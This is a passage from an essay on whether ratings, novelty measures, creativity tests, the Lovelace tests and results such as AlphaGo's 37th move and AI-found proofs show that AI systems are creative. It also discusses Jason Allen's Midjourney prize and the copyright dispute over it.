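High ratings are weaker evidence of creativity when developers tune their programs on ratings. Suppose a researcher is 20 percent confident that a program is creative, and expects a creative program to get high ratings 90 percent of the time. If an uncreative program would get them only 10 percent of the time, high ratings should raise the researcher's confidence to 69 percent. But a program tuned on ratings may get high ratings 80 percent of the time even if it is uncreative, and then they should raise the researcher's confidence only to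 22 percent. Viewers are just as sincere in the second case and enjoy the pictures just as much, but high ratings are now nearly as likely whether or not the program is creative. By this reasoning, CAN's scores in 2017 were better evidence than a current generator's would be, because CAN learned from paintings and never from viewers' ratings.

Tuning a generator to please people doesn't show that it is uncreative. Human artists learn from their audiences too, and nobody concludes that a portrait painter who notices which pictures sell and paints more like them isn't creative. After tuning, though, the generator's ability to please people is poor evidence of whether it is creative, and the same is true of a painter who has spent twenty years learning one town's tastes.

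The model also gives each picture a single score for all viewers. Like an average liking rating, that score can't show whether a picture divides its audience, so tuning a generator on pooled choices does little to encourage divisive pictures. This matters most where people disagree a lot, as the general readers of literary passages did.

Tuning can pass on raters' attitudes as well as their taste. Haverals suggests that the AI models in his experiment learned people's bias against machine-made work during training, partly from the preference data that developers used to align them. If he is right, developers who replace human raters with AI ones will get a copy of human judgement that exaggerates at least this bias.

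### Prejudice or a fair response

Most researchers call the label effect a bias because the pictures are identical, so nothing in them can explain a difference in the scores. *Defending humankind* explains the difference as a defence of human uniqueness, on the theory that creative machines threaten people's belief that art belongs to humans. Chen and colleagues' review adds that the effect is stronger among people who think only humans can be creative. On this reading, labelled ratings are evidence about the raters, and researchers should trust the blind ratings. This reading would also confirm the part of Colton's vicious circle in which people give software's pictures lower marks because they presume software can't be creative.

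The other reading is that people are right to care about a work's origin. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025), a review, describes how people's evaluations of human-made art also change when they learn about the artist's life, the intended message or the skill involved. Bellaiche and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred paintings labelled as originals to identical ones labelled as forgeries, a preference few would call prejudice against forgers. If a work is profound partly because somebody meant something by it, then a viewer who lowers its profundity score on learning that nobody did is correcting a mistake. On this reading, labelled ratings are better informed than blind ones, which leave out something that matters.

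Each reading is difficult to reconcile with some of the evidence. An instinctive dislike of machines should show at a glance, but Wang and colleagues found that most of the effect appears when people stop to think about what a painting means. That fits the view that people have a reason for responding to the painting's origin. But the thirty-word descriptions in the third experiment narrowed the gap even though they gave no information about origin. Apparently, some viewers had stopped looking for meaning once they saw the AI label, and found some when they had help. The effect on perception is even harder to justify, since a red is no duller because a program chose it, but that effect is small and the evidence for it comes from only six studies.

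Wang and colleagues also point out that some people rate AI art lower for ethical reasons, such as the use of artists' work without consent or the loss of artists' jobs. These may be good reasons not to buy a picture, but they are not reasons to think it less beautiful. If people rate only how much they like a picture, their ratings can't separate ethical objections from judgments of its beauty.

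The word "bias" also leaves open which scores are wrong. Every painting in the experiments by Bellaiche and by Wang was AI-made, so only the "human" labels were false. People may have marked the paintings down because of the AI label, or up because of the "human" one. Bellaiche and colleagues concede that "pro-human bias" would be as reasonable a name as "anti-AI bias". An unlabelled group would help to show which label changes the scores, though its members would still be guessing who made the paintings.

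Most likely, both readings are partly right. Prejudice probably explains more of the effect on colour, and a fair response more of the effect on profundity. But a response can be fair only if the label is accurate, and de Rooij doubts that many of the labels were. He told Dolan that many of the experiments presented AI as an independent artist, whereas artists typically use it as a material that responds to them. Viewers who find a picture empty because they were told a machine made it alone may be reasoning well from a false description.

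## How novelty is measured and whether value is needed

People can love a copy, so liking a work doesn't show that it is new, although premise 2 of the argument from ratings requires it to. In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, Wiggins (2006) calls a work novel if nothing identical or similar existed before it in the context where its maker produced it. Anyone who calls a picture new therefore has to choose what to compare it with and decide how similar is too similar.

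Suppose a user asks an image generator for a lighthouse made of teapots. A researcher finds the closest earlier picture in each of four collections and scores its similarity from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The scores are invented.

| Compared with | Closest match | Similarity | New if the cut-off is 0.9? | New if the cut-off is 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user has seen | A photograph of a lighthouse | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
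| The generator's training data | A painting of a teapot-shaped house | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| Everything that anyone else has made | A 1930s poster in a museum drawer | 0.85 | Yes | No |
| The generator's earlier pictures | A teapot lighthouse made for somebody else last week | 0.95 | No | No |

A user who has seen nothing like a generated picture will probably call it highly original. But testing for Boden's H-creativity means comparing the picture with everything anyone else has made. P-creativity is harder to apply to a generator, because "new to the generator" could mean new compared with its training data, which Ritchie would call its inspiring set, or with its own earlier pictures.

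The comparison also changes over time. Dorin and Korb (2009), in *Improbable Creativity*, imagine a history of drawing in which the first marks are points. People tire of points and move on to lines, outlines and perspective. Eventually points seem creative again, perhaps because somebody has found a new reason to make them. They add that an old way of working can also become creative again once a culture has completely forgotten it.

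### Copies of the training data

Image generators sometimes produce pictures that aren't new when compared with their training data. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes models that, given the caption of a training picture, produce a near-identical copy of it even when they start from different random noise. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) attributes copying to large networks that can store distinctive pictures and to training that ties each picture closely to its caption. The copying ranges from near-duplicates to pictures that only echo the style of a training picture.

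Near-duplicates of training pictures seem to be rare. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues looked for them among the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in Stable Diffusion's training data, where copying was most likely. They generated 500 pictures from each caption and found near-copies of about a hundred of the 350,000, or roughly one in 3,500. Newer generators may well have different rates. The rate also depends on the detector, which typically flags a copy when a similarity score passes a cut-off, and a strict cut-off will miss pictures that resemble the training data only in style.

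Language models can also repeat passages of their training text word for word. A blind rater who doesn't recognize the source will credit the machine with somebody else's sentence. Copies may even get fairly high ratings, since a picture that appears thousands of times on the web is often one that many people liked enough to repost.

### Pictures made without a human idea

A picture can be unlike everything in the training data and still strike people as unoriginal. *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested how an image model does when people give it little help. The researchers showed 12 abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 non-artists, who imagined pictures based on the shapes, listed them, and chose one to draw. The researchers then gave the same shapes to a version of Stable Diffusion they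 had fine-tuned on the participants' drawings, so that its pictures would look comparable. In half of the design, they added an idea from a participant to the basic prompt, and in the other half they used the basic prompt alone.

The researchers then asked 255 people to rate 120 drawings each for liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity, without telling them where the drawings came from. On a combined score, the artists scored an estimated 0.35 higher than the non-artists, 0.43 higher than the model with a human idea and 0.83 higher than the model without one. The human idea thus closed about half of the model's gap to the artists. The non-artists' lead over the model with a human idea was just short of statistical significance on the combined score but was significant on originality.

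Rondini told Nautilus that an unguided model shows no autonomous process of imagination. She said she was surprised by how close the guided model came to ordinary people, and would have liked a bigger gap before stating outright that such models aren't creative.

The test used one fairly old kind of image model, without the language model that many products now use to expand a request. That language model might supply an idea. The test shows that the image model benefits a lot from being given an idea, but not that the idea has to come from a person.

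The originality scores may also be a poor measure of originality. Rondini and colleagues found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 85 percent of the variation in human ratings across the five questions. People who liked a drawing mostly called it original too, so asking about originality added little to asking about liking.

### The same idea for many users

A thousand users can each get an answer that seems fresh to them, even though all the answers are much the same. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), for example, researchers asked 25 language models, 50 times each, to write a metaphor involving time, and described the answers as forming two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

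Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and collected 750 answers, some of which offered several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent. The rest compared time to many other things, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. So "two clusters" was the wrong description, but the answers were still very concentrated. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 percent used a river. If two people each drew one of those 617 answers at random, both would get a river about 72 percent of the time (0.851 × 0.851), and each might still think the answer was good.

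Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the example exaggerates the problem. The similarity measure in the original study, *Artificial Hivemind*, exaggerates it too. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of only about 0.11, and any two sensible answers to one question will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison, between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of those pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, the level that the original study treated as a sign of sameness. In the original study, 61.2 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety, so some excess sameness remains under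 the stricter comparison.

Neither study can show that the models are less varied than people, because neither has a usable human comparison. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so 750 people might choose it almost as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, reports a Penn State experiment that compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot, but did not test chatbots alone. Both groups thought of unusual uses for everyday objects and wrote stories. The people with an AI produced about 12 uses per object, against 10 for the human pairs, and at first their ideas looked more original. But the AI's ideas were about four times as long, and its advantage in originality disappeared when the researchers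 controlled for length. When they pooled everybody's ideas, those from the AI group were more alike.

A panel that rates works one at a time can't detect this kind of sameness. It would have to see many answers to the same request, which rarely happens in blind studies.

### Wiggins's formal version of Boden

Similarity scores show how far apart two works are, but not whether the newer one keeps to the rules of its style. Boden's distinction between exploring a style and transforming it is about those rules, and Wiggins made it more exact. He describes a creative system using four main parts:

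- U, the universe of all possible items, finished or unfinished, good or bad.
- R, the rules that mark out a space within U, such as the rules of the sonnet.
- T, the maker's way of moving from one item to another.
- E, the standards for evaluating what the maker finds.

For example, let U be the 27 three-note tunes made from C, F and G. If R requires a tune to begin and end on C, only C–C–C, C–F–C and C–G–C qualify. A composer whose T is "start with C–C–C and change the middle note to F" will find C–F–C but never C–G–C, although it satisfies R. The composer can reach C–G–C only by changing T, which Wiggins calls T-transformation. Reaching G–F–C requires changing R, and this R-transformation is what Boden meant by transformational creativity.

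The distinction separates the rules of a field (R) from a maker's technique (T). In Wiggins's example, an expert organist and a struggling student may both harmonize a hymn in the style of Bach, following the same rules with different techniques. Wiggins doubts that changing the rules is always the greater achievement. A rule change may admit only one minor item, while a search within the old rules may find something everybody else had missed.

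A maker's technique (T) can also produce items outside its rules (R), which Wiggins calls aberration. If some of these items are good by the standards in E, the maker can widen R to admit them and adjust T to avoid the bad ones. Wiggins adds that a truly transformational maker must be "in some sense aware" of its rules, since otherwise it can't search for better ones, and he would classify a happy accident as serendipity. A transformational machine would therefore need some representation of its rules, a way to change them, and a way to tell whether the new rules lead to anything good.

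CAN falls short of this. Its R is roughly the discriminator's boundary between art and not art, its T is the generator, and its E is the signal that rewards confusion about style. (Other readings are possible, since both of the discriminator's signals also act as standards.) Training changes the generator, which is a T-transformation of sorts, but R stays tied to a fixed collection of human paintings. CAN's pictures avoid the 25 labelled styles because Elgammal and colleagues wrote that aim into the loss function, and the network cannot revise it. To be transformational, CAN would have to do something like add its best pictures from outside those styles to the collection, create a 26th style for them, and evaluate later work by the new rules. Elgammal and colleagues' general model of an art-making agent has a memory that new art can update, but CAN's collection stayed the same.

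An image generator with frozen weights has a fixed R and a fixed T, and a different random start only takes it to a different place in the same space. A current chatbot, by contrast, can list the rules of the sonnet, suggest dropping one, write a poem under the new rules and compare the result with an ordinary sonnet. This is R-transformation on a small scale, and because the rules are written in the text, the chatbot meets at least a functional version of Wiggins's requirement of awareness. But the user usually asks for the change, and it normally lasts only as long as the conversation. Wiggins also treats R as something a community largely agrees on, so a private change to the sonnet, whether by a chatbot or a human poet, matters little until other poets adopt it.

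In *Transformation Is All You Need*, Luke and Cronin define transformation without R, as a change in how likely a maker is to reach each idea from the ideas it already has. They argue that the rules already allowed ring-shaped molecules for August Kekulé, the chemist who worked out the structure of benzene, but that such molecules were too unusual for him to be likely to think of. This definition makes transformation much more common, and even a reworded prompt might cause something like it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers had chosen the new wording themselves.

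### Creativity as improbability

Dorin and Korb also define creativity by probability, but they leave out value. They call any partly random procedure that generates patterns a "framework"; Abstract Expressionism and evolution are both examples. To them, being creative means introducing and using a framework that is fairly likely to produce patterns that earlier frameworks were unlikely to produce. If Impressionist methods would yield a Cubist-looking picture one time in a million, and a new method yields one every tenth time, then introducing the new method is creative. The smaller the old probability, the more creative the new method.

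Ventura's program RASTER fills grids at random and keeps those that resemble pictures from the web. It isn't creative under the definition, because photographers were already producing such pictures regularly. The definition also helps explain why programs that choose words at random soon become boring. Dorin and Korb point out that the random choices usually have a narrow range, which the program quickly exhausts.

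Dorin and Korb leave value out of their definition of creativity because it depends on how people receive a work, which happens after the creative activity is over. For centuries people undervalued art and science by women, and they think it would be perverse to conclude that the women were less creative. This is a good argument against measuring value by popularity. But it works because the women's contributions were valuable all along and the judges were wrong, so it doesn't count against a definition that requires actual value.

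A faulty photocopier is a hard case for Dorin and Korb's definition of creativity. Suppose it starts to print the same odd smear on every page, one that no working copier would produce. The fault is a new procedure that reliably generates a pattern that used to be very improbable, so the definition seems to make the photocopier creative, though hardly anyone would call it that. Dorin and Korb can't object that nobody intended the smear, because they accept that evolution is creative.

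### Hills and Bird's case against value

Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity Without Value*, avoid this problem by requiring more of the maker. They say a creative person tends to have many new ideas, has them by using imagination, and is motivated to carry them through. The photocopier doesn't qualify because it has no imagination. They don't require value, and they give three arguments for leaving it out.

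Hills and Bird argue that creative people can produce things with no value of any kind. Gaut had answered the example of the creative torturer by saying that a torture device need only be good of its kind. Hills and Bird reply with a torturer who invents a variation on the rack that kills its victims too quickly. The device is bad even as a torture device, but inventing it still took creativity. They also cite Girolamo Saccheri, who in 1733 published several failed attempts to prove Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. They say his work had no good effect on later mathematics, but historians still recognize its creativity.

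Hills and Bird also argue that people can recognize creativity without assessing value. The Britannia Bridge in Wales, which opened in 1850, carried trains through rectangular iron tubes and increased the longest wrought-iron span from about 10 metres to 140. They say that one can see how creative this was without knowing whether the bridge was beautiful or whether the railway benefited the island of Anglesey.

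Their remaining argument is that the same ability can produce both right and wrong ideas. The astronomer William Herschel discovered Uranus, and he also believed that the Moon was rather like the English countryside. It isn't plausible that creativity produced one idea and some quite different trait produced the other.

The usual argument that creativity requires value is that nonsense can be original, a point that goes back to Kant. Hills and Bird reply that this shows only that creativity requires something besides originality. That something could be imagination, since a meaningless string of letters has no content for anyone to have imagined.

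If Hills and Bird are right, a panel's ratings of a picture's appeal, high or low, have no bearing on whether its maker was creative. An assessor would instead have to find out whether the machine imagined anything, which is at least as hard as finding out whether it has intentions.

### The case for keeping value

Sánchez-Dorado (2020), in *Novel & worthy*, defends the standard definition by arguing that "creative" both describes and evaluates, as "dogmatic" does. Calling someone dogmatic describes them as holding strong beliefs and criticizes them for it, and nobody could explain the word properly without the criticism. She points out that people feel uneasy when they "admit" or "concede" that a terrible crime was creative. They would have no reason to feel uneasy if the word implied no praise.

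She claims only that a creative idea must be "valuable-in-a-way" through what its novelty contributes, not that it must be true, useful or good overall. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines mostly wouldn't have flown, but the sketches advanced the study of flight. She says the same of Herschel's ideas about the Moon, though it is harder to see what those contributed. If Herschel's ideas meet the value requirement, so will almost any new idea that isn't nonsense. Whether a picture meets such a weak requirement could hardly depend on whether a panel finds it attractive.

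*The value of creativity* keeps the value requirement but separates creative products from creative processes. A child's drawing may be neither new nor objectively valuable, yet the process behind it may still have been creative. This distinction handles Saccheri's case well, since his reasoning could have been good even though his proofs failed.

Hills and Bird's examples show that a single creative work can be worthless. The failed rack and the Saccheri example are convincing. The Britannia Bridge is less so, because they explain its creativity by the problem it solved: how to carry heavy trains over a wide strait without blocking the ships. Solving a problem is one of the things psychologists mean by "effective".

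Hills and Bird need the stronger claim that a maker could be creative even if nothing it made was ever any good, and the examples don't show that. Herschel also found Uranus, and Nikola Tesla, whose death ray they mention, did important work on alternating current. An archer's hits and misses come from the same skill, but people call it a skill because of the hits. Boden defines creativity as an ability, so her definition can treat Herschel's Moon as a miss. On balance, the examples favour dropping value as a test of each work and keeping it as a test of the ability.

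Ratings of appeal then keep a limited role, as one imperfect way of counting a machine's successes. Hills and Bird argue in their later article, *Against creativity*, that greater creativity is often in tension with producing things of value, and that worthwhile creativity also depends on tradition and judgement. A developer might therefore get higher ratings by making a program less adventurous.

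## From a good work to an intelligent maker

In 1966 A. Michael Noll, an engineer at Bell Labs, published an experiment in which 100 people compared two pictures made of short black bars. One was a copy of Piet Mondrian's *Composition with Lines*, and the other came from a computer. Fifty-nine people preferred the computer's picture, and only 28 could tell which was which. Arielli and Manovich, in *AI-aesthetics and the Anthropocentric Myth of Creativity*, cite the experiment as an early case of a machine pleasing the public more than an artist did. Few people would conclude that Noll's computer was intelligent. His program could do nothing but scatter bars at random within limits he had chosen to make the picture resemble the painting, so most of the credit belonged to him and to Mondrian.

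Arguing from a good work to an intelligent maker raises two difficulties. Somebody else may have done the important part, and a maker that does one thing well may be unable to do another. Both difficulties are easy to see in Noll's program and much harder to assess in a current image generator.

### Who made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*?

In August 2022 Jason Allen won first prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he had made using the image generator Midjourney. Cross, in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*, reports that the contest was for amateurs, with 21 entrants and a prize of $300, and that Allen signed the picture "Jason M Allen via Midjourney". The judges didn't realize that he had used AI, but they agreed afterwards that they would have given him the prize anyway. So the picture did well in something close to a blind rating. Cross then asks what the artist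 has achieved, a question the philosopher Denis Dutton had asked about forgeries.

Allen's attempt to register the copyright left an unusually full record of how he worked. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (2023), he entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times, specifying the subject, genre, tone, period and use of colour. Midjourney returned pictures in sets of four, and after generating hundreds he kept one "acceptable" panel. He then used Photoshop to remove a crack in the floor, a misshapen tower and a blemish in the sky, and enlarged the result with another AI program. The law firm Romano Law reports that Allen claimed to have spent more than 100 hours refining the prompts, choosing pictures and editing.

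Midjourney had learned from pictures by a vast number of artists and photographers, none of whom shared the prize. If one painter's work had been missing from the training data, Allen's picture would probably have looked much the same, but if all their work had been missing, there would have been no picture. The Tech (2025) reports that the researcher Ziv Epstein worries that treating AI systems as if they were people takes credit from human artists and gives it to the technologists. In a roundtable by Avdeeff, Benn and colleagues, Brainard says that a generated picture shows the model's technical abilities and the sort of images it was trained on, but nothing about what the model values.

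The developers have a stronger individual claim. Vlaad (2024), in *A portrait of the artist as a young algorithm*, suggests that developers and prompters are joint authors of some AI images, and that an image generator may itself be a work of art by its developers. If it is, the judges in Colorado saw only a small sample of that work. A camera manufacturer isn't the co-author of its customers' photographs, but a camera doesn't generate a composition as an image generator does. Cross also points out that a photographer can know in advance what a filter will do to a picture, whereas someone who types a prompt can't know exactly what will come back. The more of an image a program determines, the less its developers resemble camera makers, although Midjourney's developers made no specific decisions about ballrooms.

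In Wired's *AI Art Is Challenging the Boundaries of Curation*, published the month before Allen's win, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argued that people who use the programs express themselves aesthetically when they engineer prompts and select outputs. The philosopher Trujillo defends Allen's picture similarly, comparing him to a photographer who takes many pictures and displays only the ones she approves of. Ted Nannicelli is more doubtful. Pearson and colleagues cite his 2025 article on mass AI art for the view that the prompting behind a typical AI picture is too slight to count as creative agency.

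These positions may not conflict over Allen, who was not a typical user. Helliwell, at the same roundtable as Brainard, thinks credit varies with control. She contrasts typing a single prompt into DALL·E with the practice of artists who carefully choose or even make the pictures that train their own system. Allen falls somewhere between these cases, but it is hard to tell where because he has refused to disclose his prompts, so nobody else can compare what he asked for with what he got. Even a long prompt leaves a lot open. Epstein borrows Max Kreminski's phrase "the dearth of the author" for works in which the system makes many decisions because the user did not.

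The U.S. Copyright Office refused to treat Allen as the author of the Midjourney image because it found that his prompts influenced the program but did not control the result. It compared him to a man who had claimed copyright in a living garden. Allen sued in 2024, arguing that photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in their pictures. The case was still awaiting a ruling in May 2026 (IP & Media Law Updates, *Copyrighting AI and Art*, 2026). The ruling won't decide who was creative, because copyright depends on control over the expression, and a person can be creative without that control. The Copyright Office accepts that prompting can involve creativity, and that some prompts may deserve copyright as writing.

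### Choosing one picture from forty

The effect of Allen's choosing is easy to calculate. Suppose one picture in twenty from a generator is excellent. Each picture then has a 0.95 chance of falling short, and the chance that forty pictures all do is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13. Someone who generates forty will therefore find at least one excellent picture about 87 percent of the time.

Now suppose that a rival owns a far better generator, which makes an excellent picture half the time, and enters the first picture it makes. Judges who see one picture from each person are more likely to see an excellent one from the worse generator.

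With as many tries as Allen had, even a much worse generator could produce an excellent picture. If only one picture in 200 were excellent, 624 independent tries would include at least one excellent picture about 96 percent of the time. Allen's tries weren't independent, since he revised his prompts as he went, but those revisions add to his share of the credit.

The calculation assumes that the chooser recognizes an excellent picture. A person who overlooks half of them will find one in forty tries only about 64 percent of the time, and a person who picks blindly will get one only 5 percent of the time. So the chooser's skill and patience account for the rise from 5 percent to 87. But even a perfect chooser would find nothing if the generator never made an excellent picture. Since each contribution is worthless without the other, there is no natural way to divide the credit into percentages.

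A researcher who wants to learn about the generator can at least avoid selecting pictures by hand, and instead show raters the first picture for each prompt or a random sample. Many studies don't do this, including one in which Van Hees and colleagues picked one DALL·E 2 picture from several for each pair. A published average is much easier to interpret if the researchers also state how many pictures they discarded.

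Cross quotes Claire Anscomb, who denies that AI systems are artistically creative but thinks they can produce the formal features of an image non-accidentally. Cross takes her to suggest that these systems may deserve some production credit, perhaps like the credit a film gives to its lighting crew. That seems about right for Allen's picture, because Midjourney supplied most of the visible detail, and no plausible account of Allen's skill explains how he could have painted that detail himself.

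Some artists use generators in a way that makes the quality of the pictures nearly irrelevant. Cross describes Sofia Crespo's series *Critically Extant* (2022), in which she used a generator to make pictures of endangered species. The pictures look very little like the animals, although the generator was trained on millions of images from the web. The failure is interesting, presumably because it shows how seldom people photograph and post these species. For Cross, the achievement in such work is how the artist explores the program, and the pictures are evidence of it. A panel that scored Crespo's pictures for likeness would give low marks to a thoughtful project.

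### The Lovelace tests

Even if a model deserved all the credit for one picture, the picture would be weak evidence of what else the model can do. But a person who writes a fine sonnet can almost certainly also follow a joke, give directions and notice when a friend is upset, because these abilities usually develop together in people. Readers rely on this background knowledge when they infer a clever poet from a clever poem, and nobody has the same knowledge about programs. Pearson and colleagues therefore treat repeated performance as only one of six signs of ability.

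Two tests named after Ada Lovelace ask for more than an admired work. In 1843 Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned her objection into the Lovelace Test. A program passes if:

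- it produces an output, such as a story;
- the output is no hardware fluke, and the program can repeat the process that led to it;
- the program's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, can't explain how the program produced it.

A pass would show that the story didn't simply come from ideas the designer had put in, so it's relevant to how we divide credit between designer and program. It wouldn't show that the story was good, because the test doesn't require quality. The result also depends as much on the designer as on the program. An unchanged program could pass and then fail a week later because its designer had studied it in the meantime.

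Whether a large neural network passes the test depends on what counts as an explanation. Developers can describe how they trained the network and list every calculation that led to a story without knowing why the story is set in a lighthouse rather than a windmill. No program can pass if the list of calculations counts as an explanation, but many already do if an explanation must give a reason for the lighthouse.

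Mark Riedl, who works on programs that tell stories, thought no program could pass the test, because anyone able to build a program could explain its output given enough time. His Lovelace 2.0 Test (2014) doesn't depend on what the designer can explain. An evaluator names a kind of work and a set of constraints in ordinary language, and the program has to produce a work that meets them. A referee checks that the task isn't unrealistic for an average person. In one of Riedl's examples, the program has to write a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat.

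Each evaluator makes the tasks harder until the program fails, and the program's score is the average number of tasks it passed per evaluator. If three evaluators stop after 4, 9 and 11 passes, the program scores 8.

Riedl proposed this as a test of intelligence as well as creativity. In 2014 the talking cat made the story very hard for programs to write, but a current chatbot can write it in seconds. Passing the test is better evidence of general ability than a prize at a state fair, because the evaluator invents the constraints on the spot and the program can't rely on one good picture. But a dull story that meets the constraints also passes. A program can also pass if its stories are all much the same apart from the constraints, because no single evaluator would notice the similarity.

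Arielli and Manovich describe the Ada Lovelace test differently, as showing the public a machine-made artefact and asking whether it is creative. That would be a survey of opinion, much like the CAN experiments. Neither Lovelace test works that way, and both were attempts to avoid relying on the audience's impression.

### Creativity tests written for people

Researchers have given language models many of psychologists' tests of creative thinking. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2026) used the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible. A program takes the first seven valid words and averages the distance in meaning across all 21 pairs. The researchers compared the models' scores with those of 100,000 people. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the top half of the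 people, taken together, outscored every model in the study, and the top tenth did so by a wider margin.

Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models Peaked?*, tested 14 models on the same task and on the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses for everyday objects. All the models beat the average person at thinking of uses, but only 0.28 percent of their answers were as good as the top tenth of human answers. The researchers found no improvement in the models over the previous 18 to 24 months. Newer models have come out since, so these results may be out of date.

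Earlier studies had produced more dramatic results. In 2023 Guzik, Byrge and Gilde reported that GPT-4 scored in the top one percent for originality on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a standard set of tests that many schools use. The same year, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina posted a paper titled "Artificial Intelligence is More Creative Than Humans". The title of the journal version added the words "on divergent thinking tasks".

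Psychologists trust a short test of word lists because people who do well on it also tend to do well on other measures of creativity. Similarly, a doctor might estimate patients' fitness from how fast they climb stairs, but that test wouldn't make sense for an escalator. The correlation between the word test and creativity was found in people, so we can't assume it holds for a machine that reaches its score in another way.

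Language models seem to reach their scores differently from people. The Divergent Association Task measures the distance between words from how they occur together in a huge collection of text, and language models also learn from such patterns. A model has therefore learned something similar to the measure used to score it, while a person has to resist following "cat" with "dog". Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that one version of GPT-4 used the word "ocean" in more than nine lists out of ten. Each list scored well by itself, but a person who gave nearly the same list every time would look more like someone who had memorized an answer than a creative thinker.

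These tests also have more ordinary problems. Discussions of them, with sample answers, are all over the web, and so probably in the training data. Chatbots, unlike people, don't tire or run out of time. Even for people, the validity of divergent-thinking tests is disputed, and Baer and McKool think it is low. A high score is still some evidence of creativity, because a model that couldn't think of an unusual use for a brick would have a weaker claim to it. But the score doesn't show that the model has what the test was designed to find in people.

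### AlphaGo's 37th move

Pictures and lists of uses for a brick need somebody to judge them, but in Go the player who controls more of the board wins. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to many experts, and AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. So the move was unusual by a stated measure, and it worked regardless of anyone's taste in Go.

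Arielli and Manovich argue that AlphaGo chose the move by the same optimizing process as all its other moves, and that people called it creative because they didn't understand the strategy behind it. More generally, they think that calling something creative "is often a measure of our lack of understanding". This may well explain some of the excitement in 2016. But Go professionals have since studied AlphaGo's ideas and adopted many of them, and understanding the ideas made them more useful without making them any less original. Similarly, music students who analyse a Bach fugue don't usually think less of Bach afterwards.

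In *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Marta Halina judges AlphaGo by the standards animal psychologists use for insight, or creative problem solving. The classic example is a chimpanzee that can't reach a banana, pauses, and then stacks boxes to climb on. One explanation is that the animal tried out the solution in its mind before acting. Halina argues that AlphaGo does something comparable when it plays out possible continuations before each move, spending more time on the promising ones. But she finds an element of insight missing, because AlphaGo can't apply its ability to anything other than Go, while the chimpanzee can use what it knows about boxes for many purposes.

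Pearson and colleagues list Halina among the commentators who described AlphaGo as reaching the highest kind of creativity. Her own conclusion is more mixed, and more useful because she identifies what evidence would be needed next.

Sceptics do tend to change what they ask for. Arielli and Manovich quote Tesler's theorem, named after the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that artificial intelligence is "whatever has not been done yet". People treated chess as a test of true intelligence until Deep Blue won in 1997, and then moved on to Go. Some of this is reluctance, but some is reasonable, because the chess victory taught people that a program could win without being good at much else. Halina can't be accused of changing her requirement to exclude machines, since it comes from research on animals and she applies it to animals and machines alike.

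### Proofs

Mathematics allows a stricter check than Go. In a formal proof, every line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, and a program can verify each step. The result doesn't depend on anyone's taste or on whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear from mid-May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. That month Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Nexus, a system that had proved several decades-old conjectures, including nine problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026) commented on the results in *KI in der Mathematik* when *Science* published them in October. They saw clear progress but thought that the systems so far could not replace people. In the same week, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported a "deluge" of 377 proofs from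 OpenAI that had bewildered mathematicians.

In *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?*, May (2026) describes Google's view but thinks there is "a bit more to it than that". Google has a good case on the points that trouble ratings most. Labels no longer influence the verdict, and developers can't succeed by tuning a system to its judges' taste, because a proof checker rejects a false proof however appealing it is. Luck can't explain success either. A program could in principle print every possible string of symbols and check each one until it found a proof. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴⁰ strings of 200 characters, so a system that keeps finding long proofs must be searching far better than Ventura's RASTER does.

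Proof also helps with Halina's missing element. The agents in AlphaProof Nexus are built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, versions of Google's general language model, which people also use to write letters, recipes and poems. AlphaGo had a much narrower range.

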